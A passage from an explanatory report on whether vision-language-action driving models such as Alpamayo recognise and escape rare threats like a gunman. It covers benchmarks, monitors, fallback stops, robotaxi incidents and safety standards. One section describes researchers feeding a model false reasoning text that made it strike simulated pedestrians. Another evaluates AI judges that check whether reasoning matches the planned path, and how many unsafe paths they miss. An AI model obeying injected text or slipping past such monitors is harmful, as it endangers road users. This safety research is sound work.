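where *t* is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives *z* and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recorded path. After enough examples, it can start with pure noise and arrive at a path like those in the recordings.

This design has a weakness when the danger is unfamiliar. The vision-language model may have learned about rifles from the web, but the action expert learned its paths from driving data, which rarely show an escape. The action expert also receives the internal values that the vision-language model computed for the whole sequence, including the images, so it can produce a path from the images alone, regardless of the reasoning.

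The largest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out in August 2026. NVIDIA built it from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and an action expert with 2 billion. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using it as a teacher for smaller models that fit in a car. It can also write reasoning labels for their training data. NVIDIA reports a similarity score of 0.652 between these labels and expert annotations on 8,000 clips, so a smaller model may learn some of its teacher's mistakes.

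Other companies have built similar models. Xu and colleagues describe EMMA, a Waymo research model that uses Google's Gemini to handle planning, object detection and road layout in language. LINGO-2, which the British company Wayve announced in 2024, can produce a commentary along with a path. Much less is public about the software that now drives Waymo's, Wayve's or Tesla's cars, and Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from Alpamayo.

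### Scoring a response with no single right answer

Several benchmarks now test driving models on rare scenes, and each needs a way to decide what counts as a good response. Waymo's raters, described earlier, score three possible paths for each scene. *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes its correct answers from what drivers actually did in 2,610 situations. This works when most drivers respond sensibly, but in a scene with a gunman, the answer marked correct could be one person's panicked reaction.

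*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also labels the other actions possible at each decision. Its dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from the driverless-car company Motional. A language model rates each alternative as safe, suboptimal or unsafe, and people check the ratings. Before any corrections, people agreed with about 76% of these annotations.

An action is rated unsafe if it risks a collision, breaks a traffic rule or may take the car off the drivable area. This would be a problem in the running example, because swerving over the solid line would count as unsafe and stopping behind the obstacle would count as safe. Huang and colleagues also include a clip only if something unusual changed what the car did. A clip of a Motional car driving past an armed person without reacting would not qualify, even though it would show the kind of failure that matters here.

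Other benchmarks use a language model to grade responses or driving. In *WaymoQA* (2025), the model scores written answers from 0 to 100 against a reference answer. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025), the grader also scores whether the tested model reported risks that weren't there. Otherwise, a model could do well by calling everything dangerous. *DriveJudge* (2026) includes a simple method in which a model rates how reasonable the driving in a video is, from 0 to 1. The model's instructions mention lane keeping, driving direction and smoothness, so it would probably give the neat stop a high score.

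NVIDIA's closed-loop challenge measures how long a model can drive in simulation without causing an incident, such as a collision or leaving the road, so it needs no reference answers. Stopping beside the gunman causes no such incident, so the challenge would not penalize it.

There appears to be no published test of how a driving model responds to weapons, violence or fleeing crowds. The nearest evidence concerns other sudden hazards.

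### Fires, wrong-way cars and falling cyclists

Foutter and colleagues took 66 ordinary scenes from German roads and used an image model to add a hazard to each, such as a fire, a car driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Each hazard was serious enough that both the driving model's reasoning and its path should have changed, and a language model judged whether they had. The team tested Alpamayo 1.5, an earlier version with 10 billion parameters, and three models of their own that differed in what their final training rewarded.

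| Model | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both respond and agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for consistent reasoning | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Rewarded for accurate paths only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded for matching expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

These are poor results for hazards that any driver would recognise. The best model leads in the last column by only two scenes, five against three. But none of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so the painted hazards may have confused them. Foutter and colleagues treat the figures as a sign of how robust the reasoning is, not as a measure of driving ability. Nobody has published the same test for Alpamayo 2 Super, which may do better.

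Language doesn't reliably improve results on recorded rare scenes either. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that on Waymo's collection of such scenes, models without language predict paths with fairly stable accuracy, while the results of vision-language-action models vary more.

But Huang and colleagues found that training a model on explanations of driving decisions improved its planning, even when they switched off its written reasoning during the test. That supports the idea that broader knowledge can improve driving. It also means that the model can benefit without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal little about why the car chose its path.

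### Do the words govern the path?

Verifying an unfamiliar case would be easier if the model's reasoning controlled the car's path. An engineer could show the model a gunman, read "armed person ahead, leave the area" in its reasoning, and have some reason to expect the car to drive away. If something else determines the path, that text is weak evidence of what the car will do.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber replaced a model's reasoning with their own text and left everything else the same. They ran the tests in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, they gave Alpamayo 1.5 text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the model had travelled 20.1 m less than it did with its own reasoning, so the text clearly affected its driving.

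The same kind of test gave a very different result for another model, ORION, whose planned path was influenced by text but not by the text's meaning. Braking text that ORION had written itself shortened the path on about 82% of steps. The same words shuffled into nonsense had almost the same effect, and the single word "depicts" repeated had nearly twice the effect.

Yet ORION's reasoning matched its driving more often than Alpamayo's did. Nguyen and colleagues explain that ORION's words and path both depend on the same images, so they agree without one causing the other. Agreement between reasoning and path therefore does not by itself show that the reasoning controls the car.

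If a model's reasoning text controls its driving, false text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and repeatedly gave it text saying that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model had always stopped when it used its own reasoning. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. The tests used the CARLA simulator, but Alpamayo had trained on real images, so it probably relied on the text more than it would on a real road.

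In the running example, the stopped car fills the lane, so the model would probably brake regardless of what it wrote. The half-hidden gunman is much less visible in the image, so the reasoning could matter more. If the model writes that the person is armed, that text may change the path it plans. If it writes only about the stopped car, the images alone may not be enough to make it leave.

Developers can train a model to make its reasoning and actions more consistent. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved this consistency by 37%. But when Foutter and colleagues had a person compare Alpamayo's reasoning on 200 examples before and after such training, the path had often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

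### A monitor for mismatches

If a model's reasoning and its path can disagree, software could check for this while the car drives. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this idea in *Drive the Thoughts*, using 150 pairs of reasoning and path that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives.

They first checked by hand whether the reasoning was usable, meaning that it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third of it failed, and 43 of the 50 failures involved a claim that the images didn't support, such as a car "directly ahead" that was really in the next lane. The reasoning was usable in 40 of 52 cases about following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes. Crossing the line to escape a threat is more like changing lanes than following a vehicle.

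In 26 of the 100 pairs with usable reasoning, the path did not match the reasoning. For example, the reasoning might describe a lane change while the path stayed in the same lane. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

The monitor gives a second AI model, the judge, the written reasoning and the planned path as a list of positions and speeds. The judge rates how well the path matches the reasoning from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. Yu and colleagues found that the judge also needed to know where the lane was, because on a bend an ordinary path can look like a swerve.

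| Judge | Lane data | Mismatches caught, of 26 | Alarms on matching pairs, of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 21 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 23 | 16 |
| Jev 1.14 | Yes | 23 | 22 |

Catching 21 mismatches with four false alarms is a good result for a first attempt, but the monitor is weaker as a safety check. With lane data, Opus 5.5 flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones, since many mismatches are harmless. It missed the other two unsafe paths because they matched the reasoning. Yu and colleagues did not test the monitors on the 50 pairs with unusable reasoning, which contained another eight unsafe paths. The monitor has therefore been shown to catch only 7 of the 17 unsafe paths in the whole collection.

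Yu and colleagues also collected 15 unsafe paths from hazardous or unusual scenes. The version with lane data typically flagged 7 to 10 of them, depending on the judge.

The neat stop in the standing example would pass all of these checks. "Stop for the stationary vehicle ahead" is accurate and sensible, and the path matches it. It is also safe by the study's definition, which covers collisions, leaving the road and breaking safety-related traffic laws. If the model wrote the same sentence but swerved away from the gunman, the monitor would flag the mismatch, even though swerving would be the better response.

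### Invented objects and disturbed images

A model that can reason about an unfamiliar threat, such as a rifle, can also invent one. In pedestrian scenes, Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION invented objects in 60% to 72% of its reasoning, and the two Alpamayo models they tested did so in 3% to 21% of theirs. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 described nonexistent speed bumps and animals and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

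CARLA's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably raised its false alarm rate. But even a far lower rate would matter in a car that flees from guns. By the earlier estimate, fleeing could already do more harm than good at one false alarm per 100,000 miles.

Disturbing the images can also change the model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor input of an earlier Alpamayo model. Its path changed 5.3 times as much when the disturbance also changed its reasoning as when it didn't. A tester who gets the right response to one image of the gunman should therefore repeat the test with slightly different light, noise and camera angles, and count how often the word "armed" disappears from the reasoning.

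### Three seconds

The car in the running example reaches the obstacle in three seconds, and the model has only part of that time to reason. In November 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small version that runs in the car. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). The car travels 2.1 to 2.5 m in that time, so the delay is acceptable.

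The monitor is harder to fit into the time available. With lane data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one path, during which the car would have travelled 50 m. The version of Qwen that Yu and colleagues ran on their own hardware took about 30 seconds. Jev 1.14, which gives probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, took 0.1 seconds but raised false alarms on 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge.

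Together, Alpamayo 2 Edge and Jev would take about 0.3 seconds, during which the car would travel about 4 m. To stop 20 m short of the obstacle, the car would have to brake at about 5.6 m/s² instead of 4.5, which is still possible on a dry road. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms and add only a tenth of a second, because the model plans ten times a second. But in a test with Qwen as the judge, this rule cut the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

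The tests above used models with several times as many parameters as Alpamayo 2 Edge, so they don't show how well the small model would recognise a hazard. NVIDIA describes preserving reasoning quality in a smaller model as a key challenge. Alpamayo 2 Edge also saves time by writing out its reasoning only when it needs to. If it treats the stopped car as ordinary double parking, it may never reason about the person behind it.

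### Detecting the unfamiliar

A car might be able to detect that a scene is unfamiliar without understanding it. Engineers call input unlike a model's training data out-of-distribution, and they have several ways to detect it.

One approach is to measure how far an image is from the training data. SelfOracle does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild ordinary driving scenes well, so a large error suggests that the scene is unusual. For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained two versions on about 126,000 images and set the alarm level so that roughly 5% of ordinary driving would exceed it. Among the 100 pairs with usable reasoning, one version flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe paths and the other flagged none. Of the 15 unsafe paths from hazardous or unusual scenes, one version flagged 1 and the other flagged 2.

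This method would almost certainly miss the gunman. Suppose the camera assumed earlier produces images 2,160 pixels high. A rifle 1 m long and 2 cm thick, seen side-on from 40 m, would cover about 46 of an image's 8.3 million pixels. Even if the autoencoder rebuilt all 46 completely wrong, the average error over the image would barely change. More advanced methods compare a network's internal descriptions of images instead of their pixels. But if the network's description of this scene amounts to a pedestrian beside a stopped car, it will be very close to the descriptions of some training images.

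Engineers can also train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Xu and colleagues mention EnDfuser, a planner that uses a group of models to estimate its uncertainty. This can work well when an image is hard to interpret, like the pixelated pictures on which D'Amour's image classifiers varied so much. But in the running example, every model may recognise a stopped car and a person and plan the same smooth stop, because none of them has learned that the rifle matters.

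A language model that judges whether a scene is odd has a better chance, because it can respond to what the scene means. Huang and colleagues used one to search Motional's driving logs for rare situations. It rated each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10, and people confirmed 81.72% of the clips that scored 5 or more. They reviewed only clips that the model had flagged, so the figure doesn't show how many rare situations it missed. The model also rated recorded 30-second clips, so it didn't have to answer while a car was moving.

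How engineers pose the question also matters. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) examines a safety score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption. CLIP compares each image with one group of captions about safe driving and another about danger. The study concludes that the score depends on whether the image fits the kind of scene the captions describe, and does not detect the hazard itself. If nobody writes a caption about an armed person, CLIP has nothing to compare the rifle with. An open question, such as "Is anything here unusual or dangerous?", needs no list of captions, but the answer depends on the model detecting 46 pixels.

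None of these detectors is guaranteed to work because, as Dietterich noted, nobody can ensure that a network represents a new thing differently from a familiar one. Developers can measure how often a detector misses the unusual cases they have collected, but the rate may be different for other cases. As with the safety monitors discussed earlier, a second detector adds little if it shares the driving software's vision model. When a detector raises an alarm, the car still has to choose between stopping, reversing and driving on.

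## What should a car do when it does not understand, and does stopping protect its passengers?

An automated car that is unsure what to do usually stops and asks people at a control centre for help, as Koopman explains in Fortune (2025). It pulls over first if it can. The stop is meant to be a minimal risk condition.

A stationary car can't run anyone over. A car can also stop without knowing what is wrong, so engineers can use stopping as the response even to problems they never thought of. They can test it thoroughly by cutting off a sensor or the network connection at many speeds and checking that the car comes to rest.

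The definition of a minimal risk condition largely leaves open where the car may stop. The legal scholar Bryant Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, describes four years of pushing for a "floor", or minimum requirement, in SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Smith writes that a car arguably belongs in level 3, not level 4, if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote staff when a human driver would not pause. A level 4 car must manage its own fallback instead of relying on a person to be ready to take over, as a level 3 car does.

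### What remote staff can do

Remote assistance is mostly advice. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents respond when a car sends a request, rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the car's software can accept or reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, so each hour of an agent's time covered about 340 miles of driving.

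Outsiders can't tell whether that is enough, because they don't know how often the cars request remote help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, for this information in 2026 for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to provide it.

Most of the companies did disclose how long a signal takes to travel. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to its overseas centres in the Philippines. Among the other companies that gave a figure, averages ran from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. These figures cover only network delay, and the agent still needs time to look at the scene, work out what is happening and reply.

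That is too slow for the first decision in the standing example. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 15 m to stop. To stop 20 m short of the obstacle, it must start braking within the next 5 m, which it will cover in 0.37 seconds. The round trip for a question and answer to an American centre takes 0.3 seconds, so the agent would have less than a tenth of a second to recognise a gunman.

Agents also have little power to move a car. The Verge reports that Waymo's Event Response Team, which specializes in crashes and emergencies, can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, slow enough for anyone on foot to keep up. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, about the pace of a good runner.

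All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this, citing the Waymo in Austin that acted on an agent's wrong answer about the school bus. More generally, a car asks for help because it can't judge something, and it may need the same judgement to recognise a bad answer.

### Where a stationary car is not safe

Stopping is used as the fallback on the assumption that a stopped car is safe. The gunman is one exception, but there are more ordinary ones. The Star describes an empty Waymo in Austin that stopped under the gate of a rail crossing, just short of the tracks, before a train sped past. On a fast road, passengers in a stopped car depend on every following driver noticing it. In San Francisco, Waymos stalled on flooded streets, and according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, other drivers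 steered into deeper water to get round one of them.

A stopped car can also endanger people outside it. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews responding to a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building until a deputy constable got in and drove it away. If the car had stopped next to the fire with passengers aboard, they would have needed it to leave too.

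Developers can list some places where a car must not stop, such as rail tracks and fire station entrances. These are on the map, and developers can test thousands of them in simulation. Fires, floods and gunmen aren't on any map, so the car has to recognise them. This weakens the main argument for stopping, which was that the car could do it without understanding the scene.

### The San Francisco power cut

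On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Waymo said the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Cars waited in the road for answers.

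The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) report that 829 Waymos in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. The car drove on by itself after 96% of these stops, leaving up to 64 after which somebody had to retrieve it. One Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

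A calculation shows how a service that normally copes can fail so badly. The figures, apart from the 829 cars, are assumptions. Suppose the cars share 70 agents and each request takes an agent two minutes, so the agents can answer 35 requests a minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 14 requests arrive per minute and hardly any car waits. Now suppose the dark signals make each car ask after every five minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 35 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 24 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, two with an agent and about 17 stopped in the road waiting for one.

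Under these assumptions, Waymo would need about 240 agents to remove the wait. Making the cars request help less often would be cheaper, and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company promised software that handles outages better. Koopman blamed management, not the cars' software, but the two are hard to separate because the software determines when a car requests help.

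Mobile networks failed too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and some cars may have had trouble reaching staff. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that loses contact will often enter a minimal risk condition. In a city-wide emergency, hundreds of cars could do this at once.

A request about a gunman that evening would have competed with hundreds about traffic lights. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had since introduced a form of triage, but declined to say when it would have more staff. Testers could check a triage system without staging an attack, by flooding it with simulated routine requests and timing how long an urgent one waits.

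### Hostile people outside the car

Since 2024, people have repeatedly trapped riders in Waymo's cars by standing in front of the vehicles, mostly in San Francisco. In July 2024 a man blocked an occupied car and shouted at it, then beat a bystander who told him to let it go, according to The Star's *Man brutally beats bystander after standoff with driverless car, US cops say* (2024). In another case that year, two men stood in front of a woman's car and asked for her phone number. She called the support line, where the operator had already seen the men through the car's cameras, but the car didn't move until the men did, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*.

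The knife incident mentioned earlier was probably the one in Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*. A man pawed at the Waymo's door handle at a red light, knocked on the window, briefly waved a knife and walked away. The rider wrote that a human driver "could have just floored the gas".

The attacks of 2026 were more violent. In January, a man punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside. This was the case in which support staff would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved away, so the car drove off before the police arrived. On 9 May, a man grabbed another car's bumper and the car stopped. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, he and a second man smashed the windows and climbed on the car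 while remote staff declined the rider's request to move it.

The main problem in January was company policy, which ruled out moving the car. Staff had about six minutes to act, far longer than the three seconds in the running example.

There is a case for staying stopped. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo and banged on its windows for about five minutes before giving up. The rider told reporters that he felt safe inside, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Driving off could also injure someone. SFist (2026) asks whether the car in the January attack should have tried to escape even at the risk of hitting the attacker or a pedestrian.

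So far the locked doors have mostly protected riders. The only injury to a rider in these accounts is a possible cut from broken glass in May. But none of the attackers had a gun, and a car door offers far less protection against a rifle. The accounts are a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because most became known through riders' videos and interviews. Waymo calls the January attack a "rare occurrence", which is plausible for a company that provides over 400,000 rides a week.

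Cars have also driven into police scenes that a person would probably have avoided. An occupied Waymo in Los Angeles came to a street blocked by police vehicles at about 3:40 a.m., while officers were arresting someone after a chase in a stolen car (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025, *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff*). Waymo says its car turned into an area that was not blocked off, where other vehicles were travelling. In November 2026, another Waymo drove through police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026).

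Making the cars drive away more readily would help the trapped riders but could make these police incidents more common. To fix both problems, a developer has to get the car to tell the situations apart, because adjusting how cautious it is in general isn't enough.

### Weapons inside the car

Guns inside a Waymo are a separate problem, because the threat travels with the car and interior cameras may show it. In September 2026, Waymo reported two armed juvenile riders to San Francisco police, and its car pulled over. Officers found a rifle, marijuana and mace, according to Police1's *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders carrying ghost gun* (2026). On 17 November, a rider found a loaded handgun on the back seat. An Event Response specialist called 911 and explained that the rider was innocent, according to Waymo's account in Paoletto's *Waymo Passenger Finds Loaded Handgun Riding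 Shotgun In Autonomous Taxi*. But the rider says in KQED's *Waymo Says It's Reviewing Customer Service After Passenger Finds Loaded Gun* that the first agent implied the gun was his.

Stopping and calling the police seems right in these cases, though staff can misjudge them. In July 2026 a Waymo representative told police in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, that two riders seemed drunk and were firing what appeared to be a gun out of the window. The police made a high-risk stop and detained two teenagers with toy guns (Katsuyama, 2026, *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns*).

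### Stop, reverse or drive past?

To compare the car's options in the standing example, suppose that side streets join the road 60 m before and 60 m after the stopped car, nothing is following, and the car acts immediately. It can reverse at up to 5 m/s.

| Response | Closest distance to the gunman | Time in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Stop smoothly 5 m behind the obstacle | About 6 m | Until he leaves |
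| Stop 20 m short and wait | About 21 m | Until he leaves |
| Stop 20 m short, then reverse to the side street | About 21 m | About 12 seconds |
| Drive past in the oncoming lane | About 2 m | About 7.5 seconds |

Reversing was best under the earlier rule, which counted the seconds spent within 15 m of the gunman. Driving past is best if the rule counts time in view instead. Distance matters more against a knife, while getting out of sight matters more against a rifle. So testers who agree that the car should escape still have to choose a measure before they can say which escape passes.

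**Stopping short** is the easiest to specify, because the rule needn't mention weapons. It could require the car to stop at least 20 m behind a stationary vehicle whenever a person is half hidden by that vehicle, provided no following car is too close. Testers can check this with an ordinary pedestrian. The rule would cause needless delays behind people changing a tyre, so the car would need permission to creep forward after a while. It would give pranksters little new power, since anyone can already stop the car by standing in front of it. Stopping short also leaves room for the other escapes, which may be impossible if the car stops 5 m behind the obstacle and another car pulls up close behind.

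**Reversing** requires a clear road behind. A developer could cap the car's reversing speed and require it to see further than its stopping distance. At 5 m/s, that distance is about 6 m with a half-second delay and moderate braking. Testers can then check the rule with cyclists, children and parked vans behind the car. A robber with a toy gun might make the car reverse towards an accomplice's van. The rule would prevent a collision with the van, but the car would still be trapped between the van and the robber.

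**Driving past** is similar to going round a double-parked van, which the cars already do, except that the car would cross a solid line at its full speed of 13.4 m/s. If it leaves its lane 40 m before the obstacle and returns 25 m after it, it covers 65 m in about five seconds. An oncoming car at the same speed also covers 65 m in that time, so the car needs to see at least 130 m of empty road. A victim of the gunman might also run out from behind the stopped car, and the passing car would need at least 15 m to stop.

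For both escapes, the developer can limit what a threat alarm may change. The alarm could let the car cross a line, brake harder or reverse, but it would never relax the rules against hitting people and vehicles. Testers can check this without defining a threat, by triggering the alarm artificially in thousands of ordinary simulated scenes and counting the extra collisions. The result estimates the harm of a needless escape, which is one of the two quantities in the earlier break-even calculation, and how much damage someone could do by setting off the alarm with a toy gun. The test doesn't show whether the alarm would detect a real gunman.

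None of this frees a car when an attacker is holding its bumper, because the car would have to push against a person to leave. Allowing it to push slowly might have helped in May, but would also allow a car to push into someone who had collapsed against it.

### Letting the rider or staff decide

A rider may understand a threat that the car can't, such as when an attacker shouts that he wants to kill the people inside. Waymo's riders can currently call the police or the support line, but the software doesn't let them take over driving. A developer could add a "leave" button with the same limits as the threat alarm, and test it by pressing it at random in existing simulations. In the standing example, though, the rider might be looking at a phone for all three seconds. Riders could also misuse the button to hurry the car through a junction, and some, like the two with the rifle in September,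 might want to get away from the police.

Remote staff are too slow to help within those three seconds, but they could help during an attack that lasts minutes. Koopman doubts that call-centre workers can grasp a situation in time, and suggests in Gazetteer SF that a small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better. Koopman adds that the industry isn't ready to say who would be responsible for the team's actions.

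A company could specify how quickly the specialists must answer and when they may move a car with people nearby. It could then rehearse attacks on a closed track, with actors, toy guns and false emergency calls, and count how often staff leave a rider in danger or drive the car away from a harmless person. The car would have to stop far enough from the gunman for its passengers to survive until staff responded.

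## What do regulators and safety standards accept in place of proof?

A developer could complete all of these tests and rehearsals without proving that the car handles threats nobody has described. Instead of proof, regulators and standards bodies increasingly accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How a safety case works

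The developer starts with a top claim, such as "this taxi is acceptably safe in Phoenix", and divides it into narrower claims that would together make it true. The developer keeps dividing until a test report or calculation can support each claim directly. A good safety case also lists doubts, often called defeaters: specific reasons a claim might be false or its evidence weak. The developer has to answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

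Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe assurance as a process that should make it rational to believe that the rate of harmful behaviour will stay below a stated limit, such as one failure in a million demands.

Suppose a developer's top claim is that the car responds acceptably to people who act threateningly, including in situations nobody has described. The safety case might look like this.

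| Claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car detects the people and objects that make up a threat | Staged scenes with weapons at various distances | At 40 m, a rifle barrel is about one pixel wide |
| 2. It recognises the threats that testers have described | Paired scenes with a rifle and an umbrella | Staged weapons may be too easy to spot |
| 3. It responds acceptably to the threats it recognises | Simulated escapes, scored by trained raters | Raters may disagree about whether to reverse or drive past |
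| 4. Its good behaviour carries over to threats nobody has described | **None** | Every test uses a threat that somebody has described |

The top claim depends on all four supporting claims. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the first three, and treats them as independent, can be about 86% sure that all three are true. If the reviewer gives the fourth even odds, confidence in the top claim falls to 43%.

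Researchers could provide some evidence for the fourth claim by running the experiment suggested earlier, which tests driving systems on a category of scenes the developers have never seen. Good results on several hidden categories would make the claim more believable, although somebody would still have thought of each category. Published templates don't fill this gap. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) provides templates for vision-language-action models, but they concentrate on instructions that people give the car. They might help when a passenger shouts "drive!", but not when a gunman appears and nobody mentions him.

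The developer can also drop the fourth claim by weakening the top one. The top claim could instead be that the car responds acceptably to all reasonably foreseeable threats, or that threats of every kind together cause less than a stated amount of harm. Driven miles can partly support the second version. Standards and laws mostly rely on these two versions.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. In Hodge and colleagues' summary of its steps, developers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness and lead to a hazardous event (clause 7). They reduce the risk (clause 8), which Hodge and colleagues link to the principle of continuing until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Developers then plan their verification (clause 9) and show that the car handles the known hazards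 (clause 10).

Clause 11 requires developers to look for unknown scenarios, using methods such as simulation and randomised testing, and the evidence as a whole must show that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level. A developer could therefore comply without ever testing how the car responds to a gunman, as long as the random tests and road miles revealed few enough unexpected hazards. Even if a test did include a gunman, a car that stopped normally beside him would probably not be counted as a hazard.

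UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and written mainly by Koopman, bases assessment on the safety case. The case has to cover the whole system, including its machine learning, its maintenance and the people who operate it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and developers must deal with those that apply or justify leaving them out. Someone independent of the development team assesses the case. UL 4600 sets no minimum number of test miles and no maximum crash rate.

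UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking the safety case after the car goes into service. They attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to claims in the safety case and give each a threshold. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt, and the developer has to find out why and correct the car or the safety case.

This could work for the standing example even if the car doesn't recognise weapons. A company could compare its logs with police reports and count how often a car stopped within 15 m of someone the police had recorded as armed at that place and time. A rising count would reveal the neat stops that look ordinary in the car's own data.

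ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles. As Hodge and colleagues describe it, developers must generate artificial edge cases to find gaps in the training data and the model, look for inconsistent behaviour, and check how well the model generalises. Together these requirements set a goal close to the fourth claim, but the document leaves open how to verify or measure any of them in practice.

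None of these three documents is a law. Companies follow them voluntarily, or because a customer, an insurer or a regulator expects it.

### Who decides, and when

The main laws differ in who judges a case that no rule covers, and in whether that happens before or after somebody is hurt.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Who judges an uncovered case | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | The national authority that grants approval | Before sale, then through the manufacturer's reports |
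| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, mostly for limited numbers of cars | The approval authority if the case is foreseeable, otherwise the manufacturer first | Before sale if foreseeable, otherwise in service |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but its main approval scheme is not yet running | The transport secretary, then government inspectors | Before approval, then after an incident |
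| US federal law | In force, with no special standard for automated driving | The manufacturer, then NHTSA | In service, sometimes before any harm |
| California's permit rules | In force | The Department of Motor Vehicles | Before service, then after an incident |

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is a template that countries such as the United States and China may or may not put into their own law.

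The binding regulation is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will fail if more than a fifth of the countries object.

Under both texts, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that under the template, authorities may require demonstrations, audits or extra tests in addition to documents.

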